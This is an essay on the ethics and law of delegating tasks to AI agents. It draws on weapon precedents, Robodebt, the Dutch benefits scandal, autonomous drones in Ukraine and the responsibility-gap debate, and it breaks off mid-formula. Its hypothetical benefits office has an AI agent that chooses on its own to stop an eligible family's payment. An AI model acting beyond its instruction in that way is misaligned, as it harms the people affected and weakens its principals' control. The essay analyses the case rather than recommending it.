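# When Delegating to AI Changes an Action's Moral Character

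## What can change when a task is handed over

Delegation means giving a task to someone or something else to carry out. Ministers act through officials and shoppers through couriers, and since the Second World War armies have acted through weapons that steer themselves. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long had to work out whether a person who orders an action has done it themselves, whether delegating it was allowed, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. People now also delegate long tasks to AI systems that carry them out on their own, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the old answers still apply.

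### Principals, delegates and AI agents

The *principal* is the person or body that hands over a task, and the *delegate* is whatever carries it out, whether a person, an office, a fixed rule, a weapon or an AI. Much writing on the subject calls the delegate an "agent", which causes confusion because that word already has several meanings. In law, as *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises it, an agent carries out an instruction for a known principal, binds that principal by doing so, and owes the principal loyalty. In economics, an agent is a delegate with interests of its own, who may shirk or hide information. In moral philosophy, a "moral agent" is a being that can deserve praise or blame.

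An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own means. It need not be an agent in any of the senses above. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between systems that pursue goals by acting and systems that only answer, prepare information or ask permission at each step. The legal definition of an agent fits AI agents badly because it is hard to establish what an AI agent knew or ought to have known, or where its authority ended.

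Delegating also involves more than splitting up work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and allows either party to be a human or an AI. A principal can easily transfer authority to software by handing over a password. Whether responsibility can also be transferred to software is disputed, and a definition can't settle the question.

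What AI agents do without asking has changed quickly. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an early agent that worked through its own web browser (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). The company had trained it to ask before placing an order or sending an email, and to decline banking transactions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*. OpenAI's current personal agents, called Dots, take more initiative. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user has connected. Since December 2, they have been available to anyone with a $20 monthly subscription.

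Users can now partly control how often ChatGPT stops to ask about a connected app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, which range from asking before reading anything, through reading freely and taking "low-risk" actions freely, to performing every supported action without asking. The general menu leaves out that last setting, though some individual apps offer it. When a Dot, a ChatGPT feature, shops with the new ChatGPT Wallet, the user still reviews the basket and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026). Some coding tools, by contrast, approve many of an agent's steps automatically.

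### Three things "moral character" can mean

The question of whether delegating to an AI changes an action's *moral character* may be about any of three things: whether the action was permissible, what kind of act it was (a gift or a loan, a killing or an accident), and who is to blame for it and how much.

The blame a person deserves for an act can change even when the kind of act and its wrongness stay the same. Suppose a clerk in a housing office shreds a tenant's valid complaint. In one version, he does it as a favour to the landlord, an old friend. In another, his supervisor has threatened to sack him unless he destroys it that afternoon. He does the same kind of act in both versions, and it is wrong in both, since fear for one's job does not entitle anyone to destroy another person's claim. But he deserves less blame when he acts under the threat, and his supervisor deserves a good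 deal of blame for making it.

The kind of act can also change by itself. If a woman hands her neighbour a ladder, whether she has given it or lent it depends on what the two of them understood, and so does what the neighbour owes her, though nobody has done anything wrong either way.

It is harder to change only an action's permissibility, because philosophers disagree about what permissibility depends on. A pharmacist dispenses pills from a bottle that the manufacturer mislabelled, and the patient dies. Some would call the dispensing wrong but blameless, because of what was in the bottle. Others would call it permissible, because the pharmacist had every reason to trust the label. This disagreement matters for delegation because the principal often knows little about what the delegate will do.

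*Answerability*, the duty to explain and justify an outcome to those affected, is closely related to blame but can hold without fault. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal of an AI agent has a strict form of this duty because the principal had an earlier chance to take precautions.

Keeping permissibility, blame and the kind of act separate prevents some bad inferences. If an office's software harms someone and no one can fairly be blamed (a *responsibility gap*, if someone normally would be), the office may still have acted impermissibly. A principal can also be fully to blame without having done the same kind of thing as someone who acts in person.

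### Swapping the delegate

Comparing cases with the same instruction and outcome but different delegates helps to isolate what the delegate contributes morally. We need to ask separately whether the cases differ in permissibility, kind of act and blame.

Holding the outcome fixed sets aside the most common reason for preferring one delegate to another, which is that it does the job better. If an AI agent makes half as many mistakes as an official, that is a good reason to use the agent, but the reason concerns results and would apply equally to an official who made as few mistakes.

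One weakness of the test is that the same words can convey different things to different delegates. Baum and colleagues describe human delegation as relying on a shared understanding that the manager can check. Subordinates learn what the organisation cares about through training and office life, and the manager can ask whether they see why a task matters. An AI agent has not learned this way, and talking to it may not reliably correct it. So an official may understand much more from a four-word order than its literal meaning. Since this is a difference between delegates, it is best treated as one of the test's findings, but anyone applying the test has to check what "the same instruction" conveys to each delegate.

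Some differences also appear only across many decisions. One mistaken decision looks the same whether the delegate handles forty files a week or forty thousand a night, so the swap has to cover the whole run of decisions as well as the single one. For a few acts, such as an apology, the outcome cannot be held fixed, because the recipient wanted a particular person to perform them. A feature that makes no difference in one setting may make a large one in another, which is a reason to try the test on different kinds of cases.

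### A stopped payment and a strike

A benefits office pays food money to families on low incomes. Its director gives an order to reduce overpayments. Some weeks later, one family's payment stops. The mother's employer had entered a one-off sum of back pay as a regular wage, so the payroll records made her income look too high. The family qualifies for the money but goes a month without it.

An official might have done this after reading the file and trusting the payroll figure. The office's computer might have applied a fixed rule that stops every payment where declared income and payroll income differ by more than a set amount. The director might have hired a contractor whose staff check files by their own methods. Or the director might have given an AI agent access to the files and the payment system and told it to reduce overpayments. In that case, the agent chose to compare payroll records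 and to stop the money before writing to the family.

As far as public reporting shows, real offices have not quite reached that last version. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, in Newsweek, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI that analyses cases in SNAP, the American food-aid programme, and flags possible problems, which is well short of stopping payments. The pressure behind the director's order is real. Under a recent federal law, most states whose payment error rate is 6 percent or more will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost of benefits, and the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent. That rate counts both underpayments and overpayments, so the fictional director's order addresses only one of the two kinds of error. A financial executive quoted by Blake points out that states could also save money by making proof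 of eligibility harder to supply, including for people who qualify. Any of the four delegates could choose that method. State and local governments have begun to experiment with AI that takes actions on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Urban Institute Urges Guardrails as Governments Experiment With Agentic AI* (2026).

In the other case, a military commander orders an attack on the enemy's fuel supply in a town. In all three versions of the case, a fuel store burns and a man walking past it dies. In the first, the commander sends a soldier, who finds the store, looks up and down the street, and fires. In the second, the commander picks the store as the target and uses a homing missile, leaving only the steering to the machine. In the third, the commander sends a drone to the town with a general description of what to hit, and the drone picks the store. The order cannot be identical in all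 three versions, because someone has to choose the missile's target, while the soldier and the drone can both work from a less specific order.

This version may already have a real counterpart. On July 6, 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the remains of this drone and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on The New York Times. Experts think these were the first deaths that Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), which cites the same newspaper. The evidence is wreckage as interpreted by one side in the war.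 On this account, the software had picked the petrol station as its target, but the three people died because the drone crashed, as they might have if an ordinary missile had crashed there.

The two cases differ in reversibility as well as stakes. The office can still pay the family what it owes, late and with an apology, but nobody can undo the harm to the man by the fuel store. Tomašev and colleagues argue that how a task is delegated should depend partly on its reversibility, with stricter safeguards where the effects cannot be undone. The office also decides thousands of such cases under a standing duty to the families it pays, whereas the commander gives one order about one town.

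### Continuity, break and the ground between

The *continuity view* holds that delegating to AI raises no new moral questions, though it may make old ones more pressing. Someone who holds this view can accept that AI agents are dangerous, or that tracing the blame for what they do is slow and expensive. They would still say the questions are familiar, because principals have always relied on delegates they could not watch or fully understand, and have always been tempted to use them to avoid responsibility.

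Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likened giving work to a Dot to giving it to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", in a speech covered by CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. That is a sales pitch about what the product can do. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) offer the continuity view something more useful in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Maritime courts have long dealt with a similar problem. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law lets the injured party sue the ship, without supposing that it is conscious, and a court can seize it and sell it to pay the judgment. This is a good precedent for accountability, but it has less to do with whether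 an act is permissible or what kind of act it is, so the continuity view needs other precedents for those.

The *break view* holds that delegating to AI differs in kind from earlier delegation, for all actions or for some. One argument for it concerns who chooses and who can deserve blame. Officials and soldiers choose how to carry out an order and deserve blame if they choose badly. Missiles and fixed rules deserve no blame, but they also choose very little. An AI agent chooses a great deal, yet on this view it can no more deserve blame than a missile can.

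In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) argues that blaming someone means holding attitudes such as resentment towards them, and that these attitudes fit only beings that grasp moral reasons. On this view, a computer cannot grasp moral reasons unless it is conscious and feels pleasure and pain. Until someone builds such a computer, a person harmed by a computer's decision has nobody to accuse of wronging them. This objection to delegating decisions would hold even if computers made better decisions than people do. Readers who think an AI could grasp moral reasons without feeling anything will reject the argument.

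Alrawashdeh does not extend this to every decision, so the essay also illustrates a *middle position*, in which the answer depends on the action. It separates "original" decisions, such as a sports body writing the rules, from "derivative" ones, such as a referee applying them. In its main example, a hospital nurse follows the guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were at fault, responsibility falls on whoever wrote them. On this view, software could take over the nurse's sorting and responsibility would still lead back to a person, but software should not write the guidelines.

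Under that division, the benefits office's fixed rule is harmless, or at least no worse than the people who set the amount made it. The AI agent is harder to classify. Its instruction gives a goal but no method, so the agent has to decide what counts as suspicious and whether a family gets paid during the checks. That looks more like writing guidelines than following them. Alrawashdeh concedes that the line is often blurry. Others who take a middle position could draw it elsewhere, such as at irreversible harm or at acts that only a particular person can perform.

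The swap test makes the disagreement more precise. On the continuity view, every moral difference between an AI agent and an official also exists between some pair of older delegates, such as an official and a contractor or a soldier and a missile, while on the break view at least one difference is new. It is also possible that no single feature of an AI agent is new but the combination is, because the agent has an official's discretion but is no more able than a missile to answer for how that discretion is used. Supporters of the continuity view can describe this as several old questions arising at once, and supporters of the break view can describe it as a new kind of delegate.

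## How AI compares with missiles, bureaucracies and fixed rules

To defend the continuity view, someone has to find an older delegate that shares each feature that looks new in an AI agent. Armies and governments dealt with the following features long before they had AI. Like a missile, an AI agent can harm people nobody picked out. As with a bureaucracy, so many people have a hand in what it does that none of them may seem responsible. Like a fixed rule, it can settle thousands of cases without an official looking at any of them.

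### Weapons that find their own targets

In 1943 the German navy began firing torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. The captain chose when and roughly where to fire, and the noise of the ships determined which one the torpedo hit. A soldier who buries a landmine has even less control over whom it harms, because somebody may step on it years later, when the soldier is at home or dead.

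Newer weapons also distinguish between targets. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, describes several in the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). Some anti-tank mines can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and some count vehicles so that a whole column is inside the minefield before the first mine explodes. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles until someone switches on an air-defence radar and then crashes into it. An American anti-ship missile carries profiles of enemy ships and homes in on the most valuable one it detects. In each case a person chose a type of target and an area, but nobody chose the individual target. Sparrow is best known for arguing that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon does, but he finds it hard to worry much about the mines.

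A precedent for delegating a decision to a device does not show that doing so is acceptable. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans mines that go off when a person steps on or near them, but not similar charges that a soldier sets off by hand, or most anti-vehicle mines. Governments have therefore already drawn a legal line that depends partly on whether someone deliberately triggers each explosion, and the device in question had no software. Their main reason was that mines went on maiming civilians long after wars ended, so the treaty is weaker evidence for a principle about human choice than it might seem. It does support the claim that the question of delegating such decisions is older than AI.

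Michael Robillard gives a philosophical version of the continuity view in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018). He finds it incoherent to say, as critics of autonomous weapons tend to, that the weapon makes real decisions but cannot be responsible for them. If the weapon really decides, it is the one to hold responsible. Otherwise, its supposed decisions are those of the people who designed, programmed and deployed it, and the weapon only carries them out.

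The argument works well for the Harpy, whose designers decided that it should attack radars. It works less well for software that learns from examples, because its developers may never have considered the case in which it goes wrong. Robillard's dilemma also seems to leave out the possibility that nobody decided. We can judge people for laying a mine without pretending that they, or the mine, chose who would step on it.

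Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they compare autonomous weapons with other engineered products, all of which have a tolerance, meaning a rate or level of failure that their makers and regulators accept. Suppose engineers design a bridge to survive any flood short of the worst in a century. If it falls in a smaller flood, the builder is probably to blame. If the standard was too lax, whoever set it is to blame. But if the standard was reasonable and a flood exceeds it, the bridge may collapse without anyone being to blame, and few people would conclude that building it was wrong. Simpson and Müller treat weapons in the same way. They care most about whether using the weapon distributes risk fairly, and in particular whether civilians face more danger from it than from human soldiers.

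This is probably the best argument for continuity in the military case, because it shows how using a weapon could be permissible even if some of its mistakes leave nobody to blame. But it depends on measuring how often the weapon fails in the conditions where it will operate, which is feasible for a homing missile. This is much harder for an AI agent that chooses its own means, because testers have to guess which means it will choose. A benefits office could test how accurately its agent reads payroll records and learn nothing about whether the agent will stop a family's money before writing to them.

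Others object to the whole approach. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) traces "responsibility" to a Latin root meaning to pledge in return, and argues that responsibility is a relation between people in which those who use force treat the people it affects as humans rather than data points. A numerical tolerance gives the dead man's family nobody to address. That objection has some force, but it applies equally to bridges and artillery.

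### Offices where nobody seems to decide

In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", meaning a system of offices so intricate that citizens can hold no single person responsible for what it does. She reasoned that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, bureaucracy is the most tyrannical kind, because there is no one left to ask for an explanation.

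Arendt did not think this excused the people inside the bureaucracy. In a 1964 lecture, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she pointed out that when a defendant claims to have been only a cog in a machine, a court can ask why he became a cog, or stayed one. It would be pointless to ask software that question, but we can ask the people who installed it.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson made the difficulty more precise and named it the *problem of many hands*. Many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, so it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that punishes people for things they could not have known about or prevented. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that lets individuals avoid blame. He proposed asking whether each official's acts or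 omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. On this approach, several people can each be fully responsible, because responsibility does not shrink as more people share it.

An AI agent involves more people in the action, such as its developer and the staff who connected it to the files. Thompson's two questions still apply to each of them.

### A rule that invented debts

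Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what a fixed rule and a large bureaucracy can do together without modern AI. The government used the scheme from 2015 until November 2019 to demand money from people who had received welfare payments. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the Commission's overview.

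The Department of Human Services had for years compared what people said they had earned with what their employers told the tax office. When the figures differed, an official might open the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. It wrote to people telling them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software worked out a debt by averaging.

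Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts* describes the start of the calculation. The department identified every employer the person had worked for while on benefits and added up what those employers had paid them over the whole financial year. It multiplied the total by the share of the year the person spent on benefits, then spread the result evenly to get an assumed income for each fortnight. If that income was more than the person could earn before losing benefits, the department treated them as overpaid. But the law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

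A hypothetical example with simplified benefit rules shows the error. The Australian financial year runs from July to June. From July to December, a student works full time and earns $1,900 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In January she starts a course and claims a student payment of $450 a fortnight. She keeps one shift with the same employer and declares the $100 a fortnight she earns from it. The student payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $450 a fortnight. Her $100 is well below that threshold, so she is entitled to the full payment and owes nothing.

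Her employer reports a single figure of $26,000 for the year. She was on benefits for half the year, so the rule assigns half of that, $13,000, to her 13 fortnights of study. That makes $1,000 a fortnight, which is $550 over the limit and would reduce her payment by $275. Over 13 fortnights, she seems to have received $3,575 too much. A 10 percent penalty, which the department added to many debts, brings the demand to $3,932.50. She and her employer both reported her pay correctly, and the whole debt comes from the averaging.

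Deanna Amato's real case was similar. She had worked full time for the first half of the financial year and then claimed a student payment. She told the Commission it was "really obvious that they had averaged out over the whole year", as Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, recounts at Austaxpolicy. Whiteford analysed government data for the Commission and found that averaging could almost never have been right. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments and about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment payment had a stable income throughout the year. According to another Austaxpolicy article, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined a sample of cases and found that checking the actual fortnightly pay reduced debts of a few thousand dollars to a few hundred or to nothing.

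The scheme also made people prove they did not owe the money. Many had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's own website had advised keeping them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some letters went to old addresses, and the department averaged the income of people who did not reply. Victoria Legal Aid, which argued Amato's case, said that when a calculation is wrong to begin with, a person's failure to respond cannot turn it into a debt. In November 2019 the government settled that case and stopped raising debts by averaging alone. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion in debts.

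### Whom the Royal Commission blamed

At the height of the scheme, nobody had decided that Amato owed money, but officials and ministers had chosen to use averaging and had received warnings about it. Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that it might not comply with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a document noting advice that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

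The Commission criticised several ministers and officials by name. According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), it faulted Morrison for failing to look properly into the use of averaging. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The Commission also criticised Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services. According to the Goulburn Post, it accused another minister, Alan Tudge, of using the media to discourage criticism, and said that Christian Porter should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had. In a sealed chapter, the Commission recommended referring further individuals to other authorities.

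Responsibility for what came later is also divided. In August 2018 a law firm gave draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had it finalised. Tribunal members kept setting debts aside for the same reason, and the department corrected those cases but continued averaging in others. Stuart Robert, the minister when the scheme closed, says he worked hard to obtain the legal advice and end the scheme. Renée Leon, who led the department by then, testified that he at first dismissed her calls to end it. In September 2024 a public-service inquiry found that Leon had delayed advice to the minister.

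Thompson's problem was real, but the Commission could solve much of it. Doing so took a lot of work. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and the Commission heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later examined the conduct of six people referred to it, which involved more than 40 witnesses. These inquiries had evidence to examine because officials had proposed the rule in writing, asked lawyers about it and taken it to ministers. An AI agent told to recover overpayments might adopt averaging by itself, leaving no memo and no legal advice on the method. If there were a log, it would show what the agent did but not that anyone had considered whether to do it.

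Robodebt also provides a real version of the swap test. In 2015, before the online system opened, the department had staff handle cases manually but still rely on the tax-office figure when someone did not reply. For a person who received a false debt that way, replacing the staff with software would have made no difference, because the fault was in the rule. Software did let the department send 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files staff had once reviewed in a year.

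In a scandal in the Netherlands, people were more involved in individual cases. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused roughly 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. It made many of them repay a full year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a mistake as small as a missing signature. Self-learning software scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant was Dutch. A civil servant then checked the riskiest ones, but received no explanation of the scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The harsh repayment rule came from the authorities' reading of the law. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019, whereas the courts in Australia helped to end the scheme there. A parliamentary inquiry blamed lawmakers, ministers, officials and judges, and the Dutch government resigned in January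 2021.

### The drones in Ukraine

Two reports from 2026 describe software selecting targets in a real war and people dying as a result. New Scientist reported the earlier event on June 10 in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Its source, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that Ukraine had tested ten autonomous quadcopters at the front two years before. They had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), published by Tom's Hardware, quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Drones with human pilots later inspected the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

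The evidence for this is thin. Kokhanovskyy works in the industry that makes such drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Officially, Ukraine forbids AI from controlling the last stage of an attack. The test may not have been the first such use either. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones in Libya had been able to attack without a link to an operator, though it did not clearly establish that they had killed anyone that way.

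Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, published on August 24, of the Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Drones of this type had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside, investigators found small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that killed the civilians was not encrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and the code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

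Humans played a larger part in choosing the target in the fuller accounts than in the shorter ones. Operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, where the software was meant to find something to hit. The software had been trained to recognise propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

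Sparrow told Jacobin that he was not sure the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the type of target and the petrol station and had decided to launch. He compared it with weapons such as the Harpy. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", so it is impossible to establish who intended the deaths under a legal system built around individual intent.

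The description is accurate, but it also applies to every minefield, and in any case a crash caused the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more persuasive about systems that learn, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and about attacks that nobody can observe. If a drone is out of contact, it may be impossible to check afterwards how its software classified the target. Investigators could partly reconstruct this in Zaporizhzhia, but only because the Russians had left the computer unencrypted.

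The 2024 test, if it happened as Kokhanovskyy says, was more disturbing, but it left even less for the software to interpret. Whoever launched the drones had decided that they should destroy everything they detected in the area. A commander could give soldiers the same order, and it would raise the old moral questions, such as whether civilians might be in the area. Soldiers could refuse the order or spare someone who surrendered. The drones apparently could do neither, which is also true of mines.

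On the available evidence, the continuity view describes both cases well. People chose where each drone would search, and the drone looked for things it had been built to recognise. Neither drone had to work out what its commander wanted. Both were much closer to homing missiles than to a drone that is given a general description of the enemy's fuel supply and has to decide what counts as part of it.

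### What an AI agent combines

The table compares the delegates in the precedents so far with an AI agent like one the benefits office might use.

| Delegate | Interprets the instruction | Chooses the means | Can refuse | Can be blamed | Repeats one error everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | No | Hardly; it steers, and may select from a preset type of target | No | No | Only if the design is faulty |
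| Fixed rule | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Official | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes, at some personal cost | Yes | Rarely, unless all officials follow the same bad guidance |
| Contractor | Yes | Yes, often freely | Yes, within the contract | Yes, both the firm and its staff | Within the firm |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes, often freely | Sometimes, mostly as its developer trained it to | Disputed; on most views, no | Yes, wherever the same system runs |

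Some of these entries are simplifications. An official's power to refuse does little good if nobody listens, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to be heard. AI agents decline some tasks, as OpenAI's Operator did with banking transactions, but it is debatable whether this resembles a clerk refusing to sign something dishonest.

Each entry in the AI agent's row of the table also appears in another row, as the continuity view predicts, but no other row has the same combination. Like an official, an AI agent exercises discretion. Like a missile, it cannot deserve blame, and like a fixed rule, it can repeat one mistake everywhere. A trained dog also interprets commands and cannot deserve blame, but a single dog cannot work in many places at once.

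A supporter of the continuity view may reply that new combinations of old features are common. A company can own property, as a person can, and also outlive all its founders, and lawmakers wrote new rules for companies without anyone having to revise their ideas about right and wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI agents need a new morality. But it does not settle whether AI's combination of features matters, because the features of the older delegates depended on one another.

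Principals could give officials vague orders partly because officials can recognise when an order has gone wrong, and deserve blame if they carry on regardless. Fixed rules lack that protection but offer another, because anyone can read a rule before it takes effect and work out what it will do. One Robodebt recommendation relies on this by asking the government to make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. An expert who had seen the averaging formula could have found the error by hand. The benefits office's AI agent may have no such formula to publish, because it chooses its method after receiving the order. The agent therefore has an official's discretion and a fixed rule's reach, but the office has no official to blame and may have no rule that anyone can check beforehand.

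This can change whether the delegation is permissible, even if no single feature is new. The director's order to "reduce overpayments" may be acceptable when given to experienced staff, who know that eligible families must still receive their money and can object to a method that would stop it. The same order may be reckless when given to an agent that has access to the payment system and no such safeguard. Supporters of the continuity view can explain this with an old principle, that people should not hand over a power without adequate checks on its use. If the office restored the missing checks, by making the agent submit its method for review or by limiting the changes it can make to payments, most of the difference would disappear. This suggests that AI agents, as they now operate, differ in kind from earlier delegates, but largely because of the arrangements around them. Blame is an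 exception, because no limit on the agent's access would make it something a wronged family could fairly resent.

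## What the person who delegates can foresee

The family whose payment stopped may still resent the director who put the AI agent to work. The director can reply that nobody told the agent to compare payroll records, and nobody in the office knew it would stop this family's money. If this excuses the director, and the agent's developer can say the same, the family has nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias reached this conclusion about learning machines in general in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which gave the problem its name.

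### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with machines that do not learn. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and takes responsibility for the results. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

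No manual can list what a machine will do once it has adapted to its surroundings. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns from the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually settle at a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. In another example, a robot pet learns to gallop to save battery power and runs into a small child.

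The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had control over it.
2. People control what a machine does only if they can predict it.
3. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.
4. So it is not fair to blame them for what it does.

If the machine can't deserve blame either, nobody can. Matthias thinks people will not give up such machines, so they have to find a way to live with this gap in responsibility.

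Blame plausibly requires control, but the control can come earlier than the harm. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it hits someone. We still blame him if he knew he was exhausted and kept driving. Similarly, the director of the benefits office had no control over the agent on the night it stopped the payment, but did control whether to use it and what access to give it.

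The link between control and prediction is weaker. A zookeeper cannot predict where a tiger will walk but can use a wall to limit where it goes. Similarly, an office can deny its agent the power to stop payments without knowing what the agent would have done with that power. Matthias points out that humans often cannot supervise these machines, for instance when one program controls sixteen lifts too quickly for anyone to follow. That is a good objection to relying on supervision, but limits on an agent's access work without supervision. However, an agent with no access to payments is also less useful.

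Swoboda (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, replies to Sparrow's version of the unpredictability argument, which concerns weapons. Swoboda argues that programmers decide when and how a weapon learns and can predict its "non-local behaviour", and that this is enough to hold them responsible. The makers of a chess program, for example, cannot say which move it will make in a given position, but can say with confidence that it will beat almost any human.

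Matthias had considered this kind of answer and dismissed it in a footnote. He argues that knowing that 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance does not help with responsibility, because it is "not a guarantee against errors". Matthias is right that no one can tell from the figure which lift will fail, or when. Most of the disagreement is over whether anyone needs to know that to be at fault.

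### The particular harm and its kind

Suppose a man opens his gate and lets out a dog that he knows bites people, and an hour later it bites a postman. The man knew what kind of harm the dog might do and roughly how likely it was. That was enough to make opening the gate wrong, even though he could not have predicted that the dog would bite this postman. Similarly, a commander who sends a drone to a town does not know that a particular man will walk past the fuel store, but does know that people walk around in towns.

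Matthias holds that people are responsible only if they know "the particular facts" surrounding their action. The man with the dog knows that the gate is open and the dog bites, which are the particular facts about his action. He lacks only knowledge of one later event. The statistic about lifts gives their maker the same sort of knowledge, so the footnote dismisses the knowledge we rely on when we blame people for taking risks.

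Courts have drawn this distinction for decades in negligence cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963, Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The Post Office was liable because anyone could see that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. In *The Wagon Mound*, a 1961 case, a ship had spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The defendants could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but on the evidence they could not reasonably have known that it would burn on water. Fire was a different kind of damage, so they did not have to pay for it.

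It is hard to decide what counts as one kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of molten liquid. The employer could have foreseen a splash. Instead, a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt, and it burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal held that the eruption was unforeseeable and that the employer was not liable, though the man's burns were much like those a splash would have caused. The decision is hard to reconcile with the case of the boy and the lamp.

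With AI agents the same problem is worse. Every harm is foreseeable if it is described as broadly as "something will go wrong", and almost none is if it is described as narrowly as "the agent will mistake one-off back pay for a regular wage". A sensible test is whether a warning at a given level of detail would have given the principal a reason to take some particular precaution. "The agent may change payments that nobody asked it to change" passes, because the obvious response is to restrict the agent's access to the payment system, which the director could have done without knowing about the back pay.

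### Recklessness, negligence and culpable ignorance

People who know about a serious risk and take it without good reason are reckless. People who fail to consider a risk they should have considered, or take too little care to reduce it, are negligent. A person can be reckless or negligent without knowing who will be harmed.

A rough formula from American law shows how far an estimate of probability can go. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

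B < P × L

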